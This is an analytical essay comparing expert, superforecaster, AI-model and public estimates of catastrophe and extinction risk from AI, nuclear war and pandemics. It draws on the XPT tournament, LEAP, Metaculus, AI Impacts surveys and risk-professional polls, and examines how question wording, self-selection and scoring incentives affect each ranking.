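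Sources also differ on the nuclear experts' median forecast for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 0.55% in both its table and its main findings, but a later extraction from the tournament's raw data gives 3%, which would match the AI experts' median for AI extinction. The institute's figure is the one to use, and it also fits better with the rest of the table. The nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of nuclear catastrophe, so a 3% chance of extinction would mean that more than a third of such catastrophes killed practically everyone. The general-risk experts, who gave a similar figure for nuclear catastrophe, put nuclear extinction at 0.7%.

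People who have made a career out of studying a danger may overrate it, which would inflate the domain medians. The nuclear rows allow a partial check. Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, about three times the other experts' 0.19%, but both groups put the chance of nuclear catastrophe at 8%. The general-risk experts, who have no special attachment to nuclear weapons, gave the highest figure for nuclear extinction. So nuclear experts may overrate their own subject a little, but they aren't outliers.

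The same rows give some idea of what AI experts thought about nuclear war. The nuclear extinction sample included 44 "other experts", most of whom must have been AI or biology specialists, since the tournament had about 30 of the former and 14 of the latter. If the AI experts alone would have given an estimate close to this group's 0.19%, they considered AI about 16 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The nuclear experts' own estimate gives a ratio of five. For catastrophe, the AI experts put the risk from AI at 12%, while both the nuclear experts and the other experts put the risk from nuclear war at 8%.

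The general-risk experts' estimate for AI is harder to determine. Alexander gives the tournament's range of estimates for AI extinction as 0.3% to 5%. The AI experts' median was 3%, so another group must have given a higher estimate, most likely the general-risk experts. If their estimate was near 5%, they considered extinction from AI roughly seven times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They had also chosen to study existential risk, and many of them would have known Ord's ranking beforehand.

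The biology experts' median estimate for the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. They expected about a third of engineered-pathogen catastrophes to end in extinction, a higher share than the AI experts gave for AI catastrophes. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey, half the number who answered the first, so one or two people could have moved the median a long way.

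Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including domain experts, considered disease less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. This is true of the superforecasters' medians but not the domain experts', because the biology experts' median for disease was 1%, nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear war. The domain experts' medians do place disease below AI, but that comparison is between seven people's estimates of one risk and 29 other people's estimates of another.

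Experts and superforecasters were much closer on the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk than on the size of either risk. The AI experts' median for AI extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction is about seven times the superforecasters', so both sets of figures make extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute describes AI as the subject on which the two sides were furthest apart, but it measured the gap in percentage points, which makes disagreements about larger numbers look bigger.

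For catastrophe, the ratios do differ. AI experts gave AI nearly six times the superforecasters' figure, while nuclear experts gave nuclear war only twice the superforecasters' figure. The experts' figures therefore rank AI first, at 12% against 8% for nuclear war. Only the superforecasters' figures make nuclear war the more likely catastrophe by 2100.

### The public's tie

The college graduates gave nuclear war and AI each a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but they may not have thought the two equally dangerous. Their median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030 and still 1% by 2050, though twenty more years should add some risk. Many of them probably treated 1% or 2% as the lowest possible answer, which would hide any difference between risks they thought were smaller than that. The public's estimates of extinction risk were also far lower when the institute asked for odds instead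 of percentages.

On nuclear war alone, the graduates were more worried than any other group about both catastrophe and extinction. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, close to the experts' 8%, but their 2% for extinction was almost four times the nuclear experts' figure and 27 times the superforecasters'. They seem to have distinguished less than the forecasters did between a war that kills a great many people and one that kills nearly everyone.

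### Worriers and the order of their worries

According to the institute's announcement, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for disease and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement about AI is therefore a disagreement about catastrophic risk in general. Some forecasters may think civilisation is fragile, or may be more willing to give high estimates, while others may start from the fact that humanity has survived so far.

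General pessimism of this kind raises the estimates for every risk, so it has little effect on their order, and the XPT's ranking could be right even if its estimates are far too high. But pessimism about AI in particular would raise the estimate for AI relative to the others.

The correlation doesn't show which risk people put first, though. If every forecaster had rated extinction from nuclear war exactly twice as likely as extinction from AI, their answers would be perfectly correlated. The medians don't show this either, even when the same people answered both questions. Suppose 43 of the 88 superforecasters gave 0.01% for AI extinction and 0.02% for nuclear extinction, another 43 gave 1% and 2%, and the remaining two gave 0.38% and 0.074%. The medians would match the published ones and the answers would be highly correlated, but 86 of the 88 would have ranked nuclear war first.

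Real answers don't fall into such neat blocks, and it would be surprising if most superforecasters disagreed with the order of their group's medians. But only a person-by-person count could confirm that most agreed with it.

The forecasters' answers about the extra $10,000, the 100 researchers and the $50 billion are a different kind of evidence about their priorities. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that when the institute asked again after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most of the $50 billion to nuclear war and the second most to AI. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI was short of money at the margin.

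### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

McCluskey recalls that many of his fellow superforecasters in 2022 saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype, like those that had led to disappointment before. ChatGPT, and the more capable GPT-4 a few months later, gave them a reason to reconsider. Alexander estimated the possible effect on the results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. A proportional change would have raised the superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to about 5%. Alexander was interested in the size of the estimate, but the increase would also have changed the ranking. If the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear war had stayed the same, AI would have come first for catastrophe as well as extinction.

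He doubted that they would move so far. Most participants already expected AGI by 2100, so the main news was that it might come sooner, and he didn't think an earlier date would much trouble people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4%. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, and most of them kept their estimates.

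## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms since the tournament

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), much the same questions about catastrophe. *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute later corrected the publication because of an error in how it had framed one question.

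The panel's ninth wave of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one directly caused by AI. A catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, the same threshold the XPT used. Both questions concern catastrophe, so the answers can't show which risk is most likely to cause extinction.

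LEAP's earlier *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, so "AI expert" has a broad meaning here.

The table compares the new medians with those from the XPT. The experts' 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), and the superforecasters' come from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The experts' 2022 AI figures come from AI specialists only, while their 2022 total covers all experts.

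| Median chance of catastrophe | AI, by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Any cause, by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | – | 20% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 4.2% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 has hardly changed since before ChatGPT's release. Scott Alexander's calculation from Metaculus data suggested that it might rise to about 5%, but he rightly doubted that it would. Their estimate for 2030, however, rose tenfold, even though the period it covers had shrunk from eight years to less than five.

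The experts' estimates for 2100 are about half what they were in 2022, but the two groups had different members. The 2022 group was about 30 specialists who had joined a tournament on existential risk, while the 2026 panel draws on several professions, so the drop doesn't mean that AI specialists are less worried. The AI estimate and the total fell by similar proportions, and the AI estimate was 60% of the total in 2022 and 50% in 2026. The change in membership seems to have affected the size of the estimates much more than the ratio of AI risk to total risk.

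The superforecasters gave low estimates for catastrophe, but they also gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. But the college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI at about five times the superforecasters' figure. Different people answered the two surveys, but the pattern would make sense if the public tends to avoid both very high and very low percentages.

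### What AI's share of the total can show

LEAP's respondents didn't estimate nuclear war or pandemics separately, but AI's rank can sometimes be inferred from its share of the total risk. If a respondent attributes more than half the total to AI, AI must rank first. If AI's share is less than half, its rank depends on how the rest is divided. With a 30% share, AI would rank first if four other causes had 17.5% each, but not if nuclear war had 40%.

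The rule slightly favors AI, because a century could contain two catastrophes. If the total risk is 10%, the risk from AI is 5% and catastrophes are independent, the chance of a catastrophe from something else is about 5.3% rather than 5%, since some of those would happen in the same century as an AI catastrophe. The correction is small at probabilities this low.

The experts' medians for 2100 are 5% for AI and 10% for any cause. The two medians can come from different people, so the median expert doesn't necessarily attribute half the risk to AI or give 5% to everything else, as these invented answers show.

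| | Any cause | AI | Everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 10% | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second respondent | 12% | 5% | 7% | 42% |
| Third respondent | 8% | 7% | 1% | 88% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 7% | 42% |

The first two medians match LEAP's. But the median for everything else is 7%, and only one of the three respondents gives AI more than half.

The institute avoided this problem by calculating each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk and then taking the median. It did so for a scenario of slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by then.

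| Experts' medians | AI catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | AI's share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 30% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median share of the risk that experts gave AI was 67%. At least half the experts therefore gave AI about two-thirds of the risk or more, so they must have ranked it first. The XPT's published medians lacked this evidence of how individuals ranked the risks.

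It is unclear which cause ranks first in the slow-progress scenario. With AI at 30%, another cause would overtake it if it made up more than three-sevenths (43%) of the remaining risk. Nuclear war could well exceed that share. In the XPT, it made up about two-thirds of the sum of the superforecasters' medians for non-AI catastrophes, and the experts' medians give a similar fraction. If LEAP's experts divide the remaining risk in roughly the same way, nuclear war ranks first in the slow scenario, with nearly half the total.

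So the experts' ranking depends heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions of imminent superintelligence. Many of the experts who ranked AI first in the rapid scenario may therefore have thought that scenario unlikely.

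The shares also depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. According to Insider.gr, LEAP's respondents described routes that included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a nuclear conflict that AI escalates. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the main alternatives to AI as separate dangers. One respondent thought the most plausible routes probably involved human decisions, even if AI played a supporting part. The words "directly caused" should exclude some of these cases, but forecasters who can't imagine a catastrophe without AI may not have excluded many.

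### AI models as forecasters

The institute has also published forecasts by AI models since September 2026, with the first figures dated 10 September. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median of four leading models' estimates and uses the same 10% threshold for deaths.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
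| First row divided by second | 43% | 71% | 65% |

AI comes first by 2050 and by 2100, while the order for 2030 is undetermined. AI's shares of the total are again ratios of medians, however, and the four models disagree, with estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranging from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The figures can also change quickly, because the models make new forecasts every week. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the AI estimate for 2050 as less than 5% in October, with the total still at 8.5%, which would reduce AI's share from 71% to less than 59%.

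The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he thinks researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to less ordinary ones. Whether there will be a catastrophe by 2100 is one of the less ordinary questions. AIRO is also not an independent check on human opinion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers. It could easily find Ord's table or LEAP's results.

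### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community prediction. In its Ragnarök series, forecasters estimate the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, the chance that a given danger would be the cause if one happened, and the chance that a catastrophe of that kind would reduce the population by 95% or more. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) multiplied the three, using values from 19 June 2022, to get a chance of near-extinction for each danger.

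| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| Engineered pathogens and other biotechnology | 2.21% | 0.07% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 0.06% | 3% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 0.11% | 8% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | – | – |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.06% | 35% |

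AI comes first in both columns. Its lead is modest for catastrophe but much larger for near-extinction, where it is five times as likely as all the other listed causes combined. Most of that lead comes from the last column. The XPT's superforecasters showed the same pattern, except that they ranked nuclear war first for catastrophe.

The 51% figure is unreliable. When 226 people had answered Tamay's question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), their median for the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity was 68%. In December 2024, 241 people had answered and the prediction was 45%, with a displayed range of 13% to 86%. AI still ranks first even at the low end of that range, where multiplying 13% by the 3.06% from 2022 gives a 0.4% chance of near-extinction from AI, against 0.31% for the other causes combined.

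A harder problem is that different people answer different questions in the series, so the table doesn't represent any one group's ranking. By December 2024, only 30 forecasters on Metaculus had estimated the chance that a catastrophe would be due to "other risks".

Metaculus' totals are also hard to reconcile with each other. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 with the chances of a 95% fall in population implied by the Ragnarök series, which were 12.16% using the community's forecasts and 3.66% using a version that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, since a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people. But someone who accepts both 0.3% and 12.16% has to believe that humanity would survive about 39 out of 40 such collapses. If AI causes most of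 them, that is hard to reconcile with the fear that it would then kill the survivors. By January 2025 the prediction on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was 1%, from 1,285 forecasters.

Like the XPT's organisers, Metaculus can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so forecasters can get the best score by giving an answer they don't believe. Suppose a site penalises forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who believes an ordinary event has a 20% chance of happening minimises their expected penalty by answering 20%. But the site can score a question about extinction only if humanity survives, so the best answer is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes.

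Even if humanity survives to 2100, forecasters may never see their predictions for that year scored. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* guessed that Metaculus had a 6% chance of still existing then and that a user had a 1% chance of being alive.

This could affect the order of the risks as well as the size of the estimates. By the 2022 figures, about half of AI catastrophes would leave almost nobody alive to score the forecasts, while nearly all nuclear ones would leave billions of people. Forecasters who cared only about their scores would ignore the near-extinctions. Their catastrophe estimates would then fall to 1.5% for AI, 1.81% for nuclear war and 2.14% for engineered pathogens, moving AI from first to third. Most forecasters probably weren't doing this, since AI still ranked first and few people would lie for a reward so far off.

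### A panel on nuclear war alone

With the research group Open Nuclear Network, the institute has also run a much larger survey of nuclear specialists than the XPT's. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters, and a sample of the American public gave 10%. Respondents spent a median of nine hours on two surveys. Few of them came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start.

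The experts' 5% for nuclear war is higher than the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction from AI, but this does not show that nuclear war is the greater danger. The nuclear forecast's threshold is 10 million deaths, or about one in 800 people alive, which is far below even the XPT's threshold for catastrophe. The two forecasts' deadlines also differ by 55 years.

The experts thought the risk was spread roughly evenly over five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Nuclear war, like pandemics, would therefore rank lower on a questionnaire that split it by conflict into five entries of about 1% each.

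The 2024 group of superforecasters gave a surprisingly low 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045. In the XPT, superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Any war that did so would also kill 10 million people, so the smaller disaster has to be at least as likely by the same date. The slightly earlier deadline explains part of the gap. The rest may come from differences between two small groups of forecasters, or from superforecasters becoming less concerned after 2022.

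That matters for AI's ranking because nuclear war came first as a cause of catastrophe in the XPT only in the superforecasters' forecasts. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 1% chance by 2045 of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people would become just under 4% by 2100. Nearly two-thirds of those wars would have to kill 800 million people for nuclear war to match the 2.4% that LEAP's superforecasters gave AI. The nuclear experts' 5% would become about 18%, and a little over a quarter of the wars would have to kill that many to match the 5% that LEAP's experts gave AI.

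## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024 of people who publish AI research, a narrower group than LEAP's experts. In the last two rounds it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal.

### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts published its newest results in September 2026. The figures here come from press reports, not the paper. The fullest report is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the main question, about the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A Czech report, SMARTmania's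 *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and rounds the mean to 18%.

In 2023, when 1,321 people answered this question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median has since doubled to 10%, but a small shift in opinion was enough to cause that. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% until just over half the answers are 10% or more, and then jump. Across all three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024.

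The sample probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most capable systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of such companies and has released 12 of the interviews. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, while Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

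The answers are also nearly two years old. In December 2024, 34% of the researchers preferred faster AI progress and 34% preferred slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the change in opinion could be smaller than it looks.

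### Four wordings in 2023

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked each of the 2,778 respondents one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. It also asked everyone a fourth question, about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For this question, respondents assumed that such machines will exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys.

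| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly (e.g. human extinction) | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median for the fourth question was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. It is therefore unlikely that one unlucky phrase produced the 5%.

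However, the wording of the question affected the medians less than the underlying answers. Three of the four medians were 5%, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%. The mean was 16.2% for the first question and 9% for the fourth, even though the fourth assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should, if anything, raise the estimate. Perhaps respondents gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

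The second row is odd too. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, but people asked the narrower question gave slightly higher answers. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap in the last column is only four percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The three extinction questions differ by only a few words, so they are a mild test of how wording affects answers. AI Impacts varied the wording more when it asked about dates. In 2023, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. The two events sound almost identical, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not fully explain the 69-year difference.

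All four questions also asked for percentages, so the agreement between their answers can't show whether people would have given much lower figures if asked for odds, as the college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT did. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that this is a big problem. She argues in the *FAQ* that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but she concedes that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which is where most people would put supervolcanoes or asteroids if a survey included them.

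### The critics and the reply

After the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

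Only the fourth question contains the assumption Dietterich complains about, but van Erven's complaint applies to all four. Even the question about losing control doesn't specify what happens next, so two people who both answer 5% may be imagining quite different disasters.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates. She thinks they are useful mainly for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys do disprove that claim, and would even if the true risk were a tenth of the median estimate, but comparing AI with other risks requires more precise estimates.

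Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes on paying respondents $50 each to raise the response rate. A funder is unlikely to have shifted the median answer of 2,778 respondents. Funders' interests could more easily influence which subjects are surveyed at all, and nobody has paid for a comparable series in which AI researchers estimate the risk of nuclear war.

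The most serious objection is that the people who reply may not be representative of AI researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers, and people keen to make themselves heard, were more likely to answer. Seniority made little difference to the 2023 estimates for extremely bad outcomes, but AI Impacts can't as easily rule out that people with strong opinions skewed the results by replying more often.

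About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. For comparison, AI Impacts cites a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, which had a 4% response rate. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys on various subjects, which found a median response rate of 26% but would predict only about 10% for a mailing as large as AI Impacts'.

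Several checks suggest that worried researchers didn't flood the survey:

- The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the questions on extinction.
- Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was still 5%.

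The last of these is AI Impacts' best evidence, since people who have hardly thought about a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey to warn others about it. The respondents also don't sound like alarmists. In 2023, 68% thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. In a smaller group asked a separate question, 55% said people's concerns about AI risk were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

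AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many of the people who hadn't replied. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part and gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimates.

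These records don't show what the other 85% think about AI, and a fairly small difference in willingness to reply could move the median. On the fourth question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 42% gave less. If the less worried researchers were only 70% as likely to respond as the more worried ones, they would be a slight majority of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts found a gap in response rates about that large between women and everyone else. There is no direct evidence of a similar gap between worried and unworried researchers. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons, but only 12 gave any, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected such research to have.

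A gap of that size would probably lower the median to about 2% or 3%, still above the superforecasters' 0.38%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that when Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, with a response rate of about 20%, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience who answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before hearing a discussion of AI risk. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Self-selection may not explain all of the gap, because the wording and answer scale differed slightly and the event was more than two years after the survey.

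### Getting from 5% to a ranking

AI Impacts asked researchers about several dangers together, but all of them came from AI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Around 70% thought so about dangerous groups using AI to get tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals. These figures suggest that many researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. They don't rank the scenarios by probability, since people may be concerned about something because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

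Other surveys of AI experts also did not ask them to compare AI with other risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 risks, all from AI. They judged 18 of these to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question used nuclear war only as a measure of damage, so someone could agree with it and still think nuclear war much more likely.

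Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

Turning AI Impacts' figures into a ranking therefore requires an estimate for nuclear war from different respondents. The next table divides the 5% median for AI within 100 years by each of four XPT medians for extinction from nuclear war by 2100.

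| Source of the nuclear estimate | Nuclear extinction | AI's 5% divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.074% | 68 |
| Other experts | 0.19% | 26 |
| Nuclear experts | 0.55% | 9 |
| College graduates | 2% | 2.5 |

AI ranks first in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on whose estimate of nuclear risk is borrowed. AI's ninefold lead in the third row is barely larger than the eightfold gap between the answers that the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters gave to the same question about AI.

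The outcomes also differ, since the nuclear figures cover only extinction and the 5% includes disempowerment. AI Impacts says it can't separate the two, but sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of what its respondents had in mind. If that part were a tenth, the AI figure for extinction alone would be 0.5%, just below the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war.

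The XPT allows a fairer comparison, because its specialists in other dangers also answered the question about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that nuclear and biology experts combined gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Their medians for their own fields were lower, at 0.55% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens. These experts seem to have considered AI a more likely cause of extinction than the danger they study, although the combined median could hide a disagreement between the two groups.

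The general-risk experts' median estimate for extinction from AI was 4.75%. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only 15 people, but even the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, 1.9%, is well above the 0.7% they gave nuclear war.

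## Polls of risk professionals and the general public

Risk professionals and the general public are further from the subject than the XPT's experts, and they mostly rank AI lower. Surveys of these groups are much larger than the XPT, but the main surveys of professionals include no question about extinction.

### What risk professionals rank

For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed academics, business leaders, officials and others in its network in August and September 2025 and used 1,302 of the responses. Respondents picked the risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 from a list of 33, which included "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". They also rated the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten.

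When respondents chose the most likely crisis of 2026, AI ranked eighth, with 4% of the choices. Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes sanctions and investment restrictions against rivals, got 18%, and armed conflict got 14%. AI ranked 30th for severity over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The four risks above it on the ten-year list were extreme weather, loss of biodiversity, critical change to Earth systems, and misinformation. The XPT's superforecasters, a very different group, also ranked AI low for 2030 and higher for later dates. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see harm from AI as fairly distant or count it as part of more immediate risks, such as war and misinformation.

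These ratings are a poor guide to existential risk. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk as something that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, which includes many harms less severe than extinction. The scale also stops at 7, so someone who fears that AI will kill everyone and someone who fears only mass unemployment can both give it the top rating.

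In the ten-year ranking, AI placed above armed conflict, infectious disease, and the single entry for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, none of which made the top ten. Three of the four risks ranked above AI are environmental. Ord also puts AI above nuclear war and pandemics, so he and the Forum's respondents differ mainly over environmental risks, which he thinks are very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Much of that difference could come from the Forum's question, because extreme weather can do enormous damage in the next ten years without threatening humanity's survival.

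The Forum's list also spreads AI's effects over several entries. A respondent worried about faked videos or automated hacking might choose misinformation or cyber insecurity instead of AI. This probably counted against AI more in the question about 2026, where each respondent had one vote, than in the severity ratings, where a respondent could give all three risks a 7.

AI does come first in one ranking by professionals, published in AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026). The French insurer and the polling company Ipsos asked 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank risks from a list of 20 by their potential impact on society. The experts put "AI and big data" first, ahead of climate change, for the first time in the report's 13 years. The public put climate change first and AI second.

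Of the experts polled, 89% work for the insurance company AXA and the others come from its professional networks, according to L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026), an article in a French magazine. The poll is therefore close to a staff survey. The respondents know about risk in general, but they weren't chosen for their knowledge of AI, nuclear weapons or pathogens.

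The risk experts also had ordinary harms in mind. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) gives their reasons for worrying about AI. The most common, at 34%, was the threat to human rights, together with bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next at 28%, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. None of these reasons involves losing control of AI or extinction, so AXA's ranking gives almost no support to the claim that AI is the most likely cause of existential catastrophe.

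AI doesn't rank first everywhere either. L'ADN reports that experts in Europe put geopolitical instability first, then climate change, then AI. The Spanish public put AI eighth, according to El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026).

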